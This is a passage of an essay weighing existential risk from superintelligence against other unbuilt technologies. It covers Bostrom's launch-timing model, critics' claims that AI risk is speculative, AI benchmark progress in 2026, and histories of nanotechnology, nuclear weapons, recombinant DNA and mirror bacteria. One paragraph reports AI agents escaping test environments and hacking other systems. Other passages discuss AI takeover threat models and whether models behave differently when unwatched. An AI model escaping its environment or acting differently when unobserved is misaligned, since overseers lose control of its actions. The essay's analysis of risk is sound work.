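Here p is AI's risk if launched today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If AI starts with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is about eight months. If the starting risk is 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

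If the starting risk is 10%, the number inside the logarithm is below one, so the best choice is to launch at once. The earlier table gave a 12-year wait for the same AI because it counted only dangers to civilisation as a whole, at 0.3% a year. Bostrom counts every ordinary death, at 2.5% a year, so most of the urgency in his new paper comes from ageing and disease. He still mentions that AI could protect people from war and new biological weapons, but this affects the result much less than it did in 2003.

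In more elaborate versions of the model, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is technically ready and then, often, to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He argues that researchers could make much faster progress on safety at that stage because they would have the actual system to study. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

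This is a clear shift of emphasis towards speed since 2014, but it isn't a reversal. In his 2014 book he already held that the interests of existing people favour going faster. He now works out that perspective in detail and leaves the impersonal one aside. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but that this "might never get done". So the paper doesn't show that he now thinks haste would make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

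The plan also depends on being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, but a lead of a few months doesn't leave much time for them. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to pause earlier. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he argues that they should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence still under development, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. That would be far greater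 than the 5% risk that AI was supposed to remove.

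## The objection that all unrealised technologies are equally speculative

Any calculation of the best time to launch a superintelligence assumes that somebody can build one. Critics often reply that nobody has shown this is possible, and that the danger from a machine that doesn't exist is only a guess.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Those are separate complaints. A large asteroid strike this century is unlikely, but it isn't speculative, because craters are evidence of earlier strikes.

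In 2025 Melanie Mitchell criticised the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of an approaching superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of magical thinking about AI*, she said his claims lacked scientific evidence. Friedman had cited AI systems "teaching themselves" new languages, and Mitchell replied that their training data explained this ability.

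In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers consider what would turn extinction by a rogue AI from a "purely hypothetical threat" into a realistic one. They say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. They argue that AI could do none of these on its own, since people supply its electricity and chips. A superintelligence could manage without people only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation were all automated, which would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. But Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could, scientifically speaking, emerge and cause human extinction.

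Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed the chips, money or politics that AI development depends on. Many papers gave dates and probabilities, which the reviewers think make guesswork look precise. They write that these imagined futures "can neither be proven or disproven" and call them "wishful worries", meaning problems that people would be lucky to have. They ran their search in September 2024, so the review doesn't cover most of the recent evidence.

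In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares superintelligence to another unbuilt technology, dinosaur cloning. He imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why the speaker expects anyone to clone one. Newport thinks people who warn about superintelligence skip the equivalent question of why they expect anyone to build it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, he wrote of superintelligent machines, "We don't even know if they're possible."

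### From "if" to "then"

Philosophers had a similar argument about nanotechnology almost twenty years earlier. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised writers who begin with "if this technology were possible" and go on to a consequence that demands immediate attention. By the end of the sentence, they are treating an improbable possibility as inevitable. For example, it is fair to ask whether, if people could stop ageing, withholding the treatment would be tantamount to murder. But some people drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder.

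Another of Nordmann's examples is brain implants that let paralysed people spell words on a screen. The implants could transmit two bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and according to the minutes of one workshop, they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that choosing letters through intense concentration is a different task from transmitting thoughts, so no existing trend led from one to the other. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about his critique, describes the same slide from "if" to "then" in discussions of molecular nanotechnology.

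Nordmann also criticised Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. This seems unfair, since Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which would be reasonable even at a probability of 10%. But Nordmann was right that "nobody can rule it out" is a very low standard that many imaginary dangers would meet.

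Nordmann preferred the way people had approached global warming, first checking that the trend was real and then looking for ways to slow it. He also allowed for reasonable extrapolations. One sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it is the stated purpose of research somebody is already funding. Superintelligence now meets this criterion. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Funding doesn't prove that a project will succeed, and Nordmann wanted people to question such visions rather than believe them.

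In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientists would have no ethical guidance while deciding what to develop. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also supports preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. Roache concluded that the amount of speculation was a distraction and that ethicists should concentrate on whatever does the most good.

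This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a danger merely because it is improbable, but it doesn't help much with the parity objection. Cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, and the critics complain that nobody has a sound way to find one.

*The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (Rueda, 2023) distinguishes speculative ethics, which explores "what if" questions, from anticipatory ethics, which combines ethics with serious forecasting. One of its examples of speculation is the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes them just in time to prevent terrible crimes. Two philosophers invented it to ask whether losing the freedom to do evil would matter, and the question is interesting even if nobody can build the machine. Bostrom's paperclip factory can serve the same purpose, but using it as a forecast would require quite different evidence.

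### The objection step by step

The parity objection can take this form:

1. Nobody has built an AI that could end humanity.
2. People infer the danger of such an AI by reasoning and have never observed it.
3. The same is true of other imagined technologies, such as self-copying nanoweapons.
4. Dangers with the same kind of support deserve equal credence, meaning the same degree of belief.
5. Therefore, AI has no claim to first place.

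None of the critics above makes the whole argument. Mitchell, like Richards and colleagues, mostly compares extinction by AI with present problems, and says that concern about extinction distracts from them. Bareis and colleagues think researchers can still judge imagined futures as more or less plausible, so they would presumably reject the fourth step.

The argument also has two versions with opposite practical effects. In the dismissive version, people should ignore each of these dangers until somebody has evidence that the technology behind it is coming. Newport is close to this view, since he says he will worry about Tyrannosaurus enclosures once somebody convinces him that cloning is near. Brookings, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that policymakers tend to dismiss concerns about AI as "overblown and speculative". In the inclusive version, people should take all these dangers equally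 seriously, so a government that prepares for superintelligence should do as much about nanoweapons.

The dismissive version of this objection sets too high a standard if it requires proof. One reader, an AI safety researcher, replied to Newport that nobody can prove a heater next to the curtains will start a fire, but people move it anyway. Nobody will ever have a record of past human extinctions. The dismissive version would also apply to the risk from mirror bacteria, which several scientists took seriously enough to give up their own research.

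The inclusive version doesn't support the conclusion. Even if AI and nanoweapons were equally probable and equally deadly, AI could still be the greater threat because it might make nanoweapons arrive sooner. Anyone who holds this version therefore also has to answer the acceleration argument.

### Four senses of "speculative"

People who call a technology speculative may mean any of four things:

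- **Not built:** nobody has made it.
- **Not known to be feasible:** the laws of nature might not allow it, or people might be unable to make it.
- **No agreed path or date:** experts disagree about how to build it or how long that would take.
- **Harm never observed:** nobody has seen it do the damage that people fear.

A technology can be speculative in one sense but not in another. A tunnel slightly longer than any existing one is unbuilt, but engineers know how to dig it. Here is how superintelligence, self-copying nanoweapons and mirror bacteria compared in December 2026:

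| | Superintelligence | Nanoweapons | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built? | No, but less capable general systems are in wide use | No | No, but chemists have made some mirror-image proteins and DNA |
| Known to be feasible? | Human-level intelligence is, because people have it; anything far beyond that is unproven | Disputed | Probably feasible, but unproven |
| Agreed path or date? | No, but companies have large budgets and target dates | No | The main steps are fairly clear, but there is no agreed date |
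| Harm observed? | Lesser harms only | None | None |

### How far AI has come

Of these technologies, AI has changed most since the critics began writing. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test in which an AI system must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. Humans could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, published the same month, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

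In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell explains why high scores can mislead. The questions may have been in a model's training data, or the model may get the right answers for the wrong reasons. One system for spotting skin cancer was more likely to classify a mark as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant marks often did. Models can also fail when someone changes a question slightly. Researchers at Apple gave models a simple sum about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Models did much worse on problems with details like this.

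These problems matter less for some of the recent results. A model can't easily memorise the answers to an unfamiliar game, and a computer-checked proof is correct however the model found it. But the gap of about 30 percentage points between Astra's two scores shows how much the test setup matters, and success at a game doesn't show whether a model could run a laboratory or a factory.

OpenAI's figures on its own research are closer to the evidence the acceleration argument requires. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a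 day at list prices.

An agent that can do half of the short tasks can't necessarily do half of a research project. If a project consisted of five such tasks, and success at each were independent, an agent with a 46% success rate would complete the whole project about 2% of the time. At March's 23%, the figure would be about 0.06%, so doubling the success rate on single tasks makes success on the whole project 32 times as likely. Researchers can check an agent's work and let it try again, so these agents are more useful than you would expect from the 2%.

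This evidence makes some of the critics' claims out of date. Newport wrote in late 2025 that the best coding models seemed to struggle to consistently produce anything beyond basic demonstration programs. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that designing safety mechanisms for advanced AI was like designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars, because the context was "still absurdly speculative" (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2023). Littman's comparison was reasonable at the time, but safety researchers can now test their ideas on systems that write code and carry out research tasks.

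### What is still conjecture about AI

No one has shown that this progress will lead to a superintelligence. Human brains show that physical matter can produce human-level intelligence. The safety researcher who replied to Newport argues that running the brain's methods on computer chips would allow much faster thinking on a much larger scale, which would amount to superintelligence. Another reader objected that working out those methods might be incredibly difficult. Mind reading should also be physically possible, but this reader doubts that anyone is close to it. Nordmann likewise distinguishes physical possibility, which covers everything the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, which covers only what people can build.

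A reader of Newport's later essay claims to have a proof, based on Gödel's theorem, that superintelligence is impossible. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove or disprove every statement it can express. But the reader assumes that a superintelligence would never make mistakes and would outdo people at every problem, including deciding the truth of all logical statements. Bostrom's definition requires neither, and even the best human minds can't decide every logical statement.

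Experts also disagree about how superintelligence might be built. The Yale Review essay cites a 2022 claim by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, but notes that today's chatbots have had much other training, for instance in writing code and solving mathematical problems. The safety researcher who answered Newport also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, but expects researchers to try something else if they don't. AI companies hope that AI will help to invent whatever is missing. Newport calls this a "rhetorical crutch" for people who can't explain how to build the machine. According to OpenAI's figures, agents already do part of the research, so the hope is more than rhetoric, but nobody knows whether they can make the discoveries that a superintelligence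 might require.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. This is evidence that developers don't fully control their agents, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to disempower humanity, or that it would succeed. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and the harms observed so far fit that prediction better than they fit predictions of a takeover.

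### Nanoweapons and mirror bacteria

Nanoweapons are speculative in all four senses. Bacteria copy themselves, but that doesn't show a machine could build almost any structure atom by atom. There is no agreed design for such a machine, and people have long disputed whether one could work.

There is better reason to think mirror bacteria are feasible. Chemistry works almost identically for mirror-image molecules, so a complete mirror-image bacterium should be able to live if it has food it can use. Ordinary bacteria already provide the design, but assembling a living cell from thousands of mirror-image parts is difficult. The harm is less certain than the feasibility, because it depends on how the cells would grow outside a laboratory and how immune systems would respond.

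Mirror bacteria may therefore be less speculative than superintelligence in the sense that the laws of nature more clearly allow them. But somebody is much more likely to build advanced AI soon, since large companies are spending heavily on it and can measure their progress. In December 2026 there was no comparable commercial race to build the other two.

### Whether unbuilt technologies deserve equal credence

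Unbuilt technologies can differ greatly in how likely they are to arrive, which the fourth step of the parity objection ignores. Nobody thinks a slightly faster computer chip and a time machine are equally likely to arrive by next year, though neither has been built. Newport's dinosaur example counts against treating all unbuilt technologies as equally likely, because he would take the fences seriously if geneticists were close to cloning a Tyrannosaurus. The safety researcher accepted that condition and imagined tens of thousands of experts spending billions of dollars on dinosaur cloning, with nearly all of them thinking it possible and disagreeing only about whether it would take five years or 15. In that case, people should certainly discuss fences.

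This reply exaggerates the agreement about AI, since Newport himself doubts that superintelligence is possible, but it is right about the money and the experts. Some critics have compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the response that it is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there, because companies are already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable.

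Giving every unbuilt technology the same probability also leads to contradictions. Suppose each one, including superintelligence, has a 10% chance of being built. A superintelligence that grew out of language models and one that copied the human brain are both unbuilt technologies, so each gets 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%, so superintelligence in general can't have a chance of only 10%. The numbers depend on how finely someone divides up the list of technologies, which has nothing to do with how likely any of them is.

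Even someone who began by thinking all unbuilt technologies equally likely to be feasible would have to revise those estimates as evidence came in. Suppose that superintelligence and nanoweapons both began at 10%, and that the AI results of 2026 were five times as likely if superintelligence was feasible as if it wasn't. The odds for superintelligence would rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or about 36%. Nanoweapons would stay at 10% unless the same results were also evidence about them. The factor of five is made up, and a sceptic could argue for a much lower one, but that would mean assessing the evidence instead of treating all unbuilt technologies as alike.

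However, better evidence that AI is coming doesn't automatically put it first. The risk from a technology is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance that it then ends humanity. Here is a made-up comparison:

| | Chance of arriving this century | Chance of ending humanity if it arrives | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Mirror bacteria | 20% | 30% | 6% |

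In this case, AI is four times as likely to arrive but is the smaller danger. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the first column. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, a nanoweapon or a mirror bacterium harm anyone, so the figures in the second column come almost entirely from reasoning. The parity objection is most convincing here, although reasoning can be better or worse. For example, a biologist can test whether parts of the immune system respond to mirror-image molecules, and a safety researcher can test whether today's models follow instructions when nobody seems to be watching.

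### Whether the acceleration argument inherits other doubts

The acceleration argument seems to face two difficulties. It requires a very capable AI, which nobody has built, and that AI would have to help people make other dangerous technologies, many of which are also unbuilt. If the chance of such an AI is 50% and the chance that nanoweapons are feasible is 10%, the chance of both is only 5%, assuming the two are independent.

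Critics have used this kind of reasoning against existential risk from AI in general. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe the argument that disaster would take a long series of "ifs", any one of which could fail. They reply that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. But harm from existing systems doesn't show that every "if" on the way to extinction will come true. The strength of the objection depends on how many steps there are and how likely each one is. The chance of five steps all happening is 33% if each has an 80% chance, but one in 100,000 if each has a 10% chance.

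A better reply is that AI would not have to speed up any particular technology. Suppose there are ten candidates for a weapon that could end humanity, each with an independent 10% chance of being feasible. The chance that none is feasible is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one is. Someone could therefore reasonably doubt each candidate and still expect at least one to work.

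This result depends heavily on the candidates being independent. The next table keeps each candidate's own chance at 10% and changes only how they are related.

| How the ten candidates are related | Chance that at least one is feasible |
|---|---|
| All independent | 65% |
| An even chance that each has a 20% chance, and otherwise none is feasible | 45% |
| Two independent groups of five, each of which stands or falls together | 19% |
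| All ten stand or fall together | 10% |

Speculative technologies are probably neither fully independent of one another nor fully dependent on the same assumption. Self-copying robots and cheap missiles built atom by atom would both need an assembler, so if assemblers are impossible, neither will work. Counting them separately would overstate the danger. Mirror bacteria don't need an assembler, and neither does a nuclear bomb simple enough to build at home. Whether one of these works has very little bearing on whether the others do. A list of technologies from several unrelated sciences therefore gives more reason for concern than a longer list of nanoweapons.

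The estimates may share a mistake even if the technologies are unrelated. Usually the same few people draw up the list and guess the probabilities. If they tend to overrate exotic dangers, they will probably overrate all ten. If the true chance is 1% for each, the chance that at least one is feasible falls from 65% to less than 10%. There may also be dangerous technologies that nobody has thought of, which would raise the figure, but we can't tell from the list how many there are.

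Even if a weapon is feasible, several other conditions must hold before it causes a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a sufficiently capable AI, a 65% chance that at least one candidate weapon is feasible, a 50% chance that the AI speeds up its development so that it arrives before defences are ready, and a 10% chance that somebody then uses it to end humanity. The combined risk is about 1.6%. With only one candidate, which has a 10% chance of being feasible, the risk would be 0.25%. Having ten independent candidates instead of one makes the risk more than six times as large, but the doubts about AI, defences and people's intentions remain.

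The acceleration argument doesn't depend only on unbuilt weapons, since AI could also help people misuse existing ones. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers easily repurposed an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Chemical weapons are not speculative in any of the four senses. But they don't spread from person to person, so even a much deadlier one would be unlikely to kill everyone. An argument for extinction therefore has to assume a worse weapon, such as a virus more dangerous than any now known or one of the ten candidates, and any doubts about that weapon also apply to the argument.

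## How earlier fears about unbuilt technologies turned out

Some earlier fears about unbuilt technologies are now old enough to check. The closest parallel to AI is molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler made famous. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described assemblers that would build anything without pollution and give people something close to immortality. He also warned in the book that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

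### Nanotechnology at the top of the list

The copying alarmed people. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, who co-founded a research group on the dangers of nanotechnology, calculates that a factory that copied itself once a day would become about a billion factories in a month. The production systems in Drexler's later designs could double in less than three hours. At that speed, one factory would become a billion in about three and a half days, if the energy and raw materials held out.

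In his 2002 ranking, Bostrom put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and superintelligence fourth. He suggested that nanotechnology would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which need rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors can find. He also cited an argument that two rival countries with nanotechnology would race to arm themselves and each have a strong reason to strike first. He ranked an accidental release of self-copying robots sixth, because careful engineers could make the robots depend on a rare chemical or stop working after any mutation.

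Six years later, people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes filled in a questionnaire about the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, give the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
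| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Survey participants rated nanoweapons and superintelligent AI as the two most likely causes of human extinction, with equal probability. They thought nanoweapons were more likely than AI to kill a million people, but they apparently expected an AI that killed a billion to go on to kill everyone. Sotos took his 5% figure for a murderous AI from this survey.

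Sandberg and Bostrom say that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant a zero chance. They also warn that people tend to give a higher total when a danger is split into named parts, and that they overrate dangers that come easily to mind. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also probably more worried about them than most people are.

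No nanoweapon has killed anyone since, but this hardly tests the forecast. If the 5% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, only about one percentage point of it would fall before the end of 2026. A better test is whether the technology has come any closer.

### The argument about fingers

Nanotechnology reached a wider public in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. By then Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had become a critic of Drexler. Smalley said *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology, but he thought assemblers were physically impossible.

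Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to work in such a small space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. In an exchange of letters that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring whole molecules together, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, which carry out a cell's chemistry, and ribosomes, which build its proteins, already do precise work without fingers.

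Smalley then asked what sort of chemistry Drexler had in mind. Enzymes work in water, and living things can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, so assemblers that worked like enzymes would be limited to roughly what biology can make. Assemblers that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said computers and conveyors would hold molecules in exactly the right positions, which would also prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He thought pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually not the desired one, and he suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

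Smalley's objection about fingers was poor because Drexler's designs didn't have any. His objection that only a short list of reactions would work was much better, but neither man had the experiments to settle it. Smalley also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea couldn't work, which doesn't follow. Drexler said his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, and The New Atlantis (2004) agreed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against it, but this is limited evidence because not many scientists had tried.

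Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children. He had just read 30 essays about nanotechnology by school students near Houston, and nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible.

### Why the fear faded

British scientists mostly sided with Smalley. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports on a workshop where many participants thought self-copying nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The society's full report in 2004 said it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. But Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by a charitable funder, points out that the 2004 report covered the question on only two pages and cited very few sources.

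Drexler himself helped to dispel the most famous fear about nanotechnology, "grey goo", in which runaway robots turn the living world into copies of themselves. He and Phoenix argued in a 2004 paper that factories without self-copying robots would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues, such as competition between countries. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, from the same summer, called such visions "probably wide of the mark".

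This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, because it means engineers don't need to build the robots. It is a much weaker answer to deliberate misuse, the danger Bostrom had ranked first. Phoenix thought somebody would eventually try to make grey goo on purpose, although he and Drexler expected other weapons from such factories to become a problem sooner.

The most careful official assessment was the US National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee said that the speed, error rate and efficiency of the factories Drexler proposed "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. The committee didn't identify a mistake in his calculations.

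The chance of building a perfect object depends heavily on the error rate and the number of parts to be joined. If a factory made one mistake in every million joins, an object with a million joins would come out perfect about 37% of the time, but one with ten million joins would do so less than once in 20,000 attempts. The committee explained that simple self-assembly, in which molecules come together without guidance, has no way of correcting mistakes. Living cells and ordinary factories can correct theirs, and Drexler's factories would need a similar ability.

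The committee compared Drexler's work to a 1903 Russian study of space rockets and to present-day studies of space elevators, which would carry loads into orbit up a long cable. The first satellite flew 54 years after the rocket study, and nobody has built a space elevator.

Committee members recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to the laboratory. By 2015 the US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to build anything like an assembler. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014) suggests one reason. Marblestone, a scientist at MIT who stressed that he was no expert on the history, thought futurists had made the dangers seem closer than they were. Many researchers then avoided the field because it could damage their careers, and the government funded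 safer projects such as new kinds of nanoparticle.

Drexler also blames slow progress on disagreement about whether the technology is feasible. Richard Jones, a physicist who has criticised Drexler's ideas, thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. If Drexler is right, the alarm may have helped delay the machines people feared.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of the idea of atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler and Phoenix had suggested that dangerous forms of it might be possible within a decade if people agreed on an approach and invested heavily, but this didn't happen. By 2017 even the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, no longer treated it as urgent. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote in the institute's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that the advanced form "remains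 decades in the future" and that cyberattacks, biotechnology and artificial general intelligence were all more pressing. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) still describes the field as being in its early stages. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the career advisers 80,000 Hours give low investment in the field as a reason to consider it less urgent.

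The fear of assemblers faded mainly because the technology made little progress. That is a good reason to work on something else first, but it doesn't refute the fear. This matters to the acceleration argument because AI can't hasten the arrival of assemblers if they are impossible, but if they are only difficult and underfunded, a huge AI research workforce might supply what they have lacked. In that case, forty years of slow progress by human researchers would be little guide to how quickly they could arrive.

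### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in England that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two neutrons, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, and so on. After 80 rounds of doubling, the chain would have split nearly a kilogram of uranium. The chain would die out if each reaction set off fewer than one more on average.

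Szilard saw that this could make a bomb, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he had very little evidence. Physicists had discovered the neutron only the year before, and nobody knew of an element that would work. Szilard tried several without success, and in December 1938 he told the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping.

That same month, chemists in Berlin split uranium. By the spring of 1939, several teams had shown that each split released more than one neutron, which removed most of the doubt about the principle. A reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. The whole process had taken just under twelve years, and a sceptic would have seemed right for the first five.

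People were right to fear nuclear weapons, but it is still an open question whether they could end humanity. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped shape US nuclear strategy, reportedly said it was absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Bostrom repeats this remark and also reports that President Kennedy once put the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and one in two.

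### Setting fire to the air

Edward Teller, one of the physicists designing the atomic bomb, suggested in 1942 that it might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the heat of the explosion fused enough of them, the reaction might spread around the world. Bostrom calls the first test of the bomb the first existential risk that people created.

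This fear could be checked by calculation, because the reaction could spread only if it gained energy faster than it lost it. Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, soon worked out that the reaction was extremely unlikely to sustain itself. The fullest surviving calculation is in a Los Alamos report from 1946, a year after the test. In it, Teller and two co-authors found that the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, even on extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses. The margin was smallest at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach, and even there the losses were about 1.6 times the gains.

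The written report came about four years after the first worry, and the bomb's designers didn't wait for it. The report still recommended more work on the question, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. That caution was reasonable. In a 1954 American test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. The calculation that a bomb wouldn't ignite the air is more convincing than that prediction because it held even when its assumptions heavily favoured disaster.

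### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The technique already existed, so only its dangers were speculative. Much of the work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for antibiotic resistance, would escape and spread, though there was hardly any evidence either way.

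In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off the most worrying experiments. The next year, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that the research should continue under stringent guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Those guidelines influenced the rules that the US National Institutes of Health then adopted.

Researchers settled most of the question through experiments under tight containment. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly outside the laboratory, and viral DNA inside the bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, about five years after the original warning, and in 1982 a company started selling insulin made by altered bacteria.

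The precautions might explain why nothing went wrong at first, but they can't easily explain why nothing went wrong in the decades of much looser work since then. The fear was mistaken about ordinary experiments, but less so about genetic engineering in general, since researchers accidentally made a deadlier mousepox virus.

### Mirror bacteria

Warnings about mirror bacteria date back to at least 1992. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), given at a scientific workshop, quotes a letter published that year in *Science*, which predicted that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from ordinary life and urged chemists to consider this before they started. A 2010 article in *Wired* made a similar point, but a working group did not examine the danger in detail until 2024.

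On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to attempts to create mirror bacteria. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that they backed this up with a 299-page technical report. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria would infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems could not stop them. Antibodies, for example, wouldn't work against a mirror bacterium, according to BBC Science Focus.

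There is also reason to doubt that the bacteria would spread, because many of the nutrients that ordinary living things eat and produce would be the wrong way round for them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* replies that a lack of predators might let the bacteria multiply even on scarce food, and that somebody could engineer them to eat ordinary nutrients.

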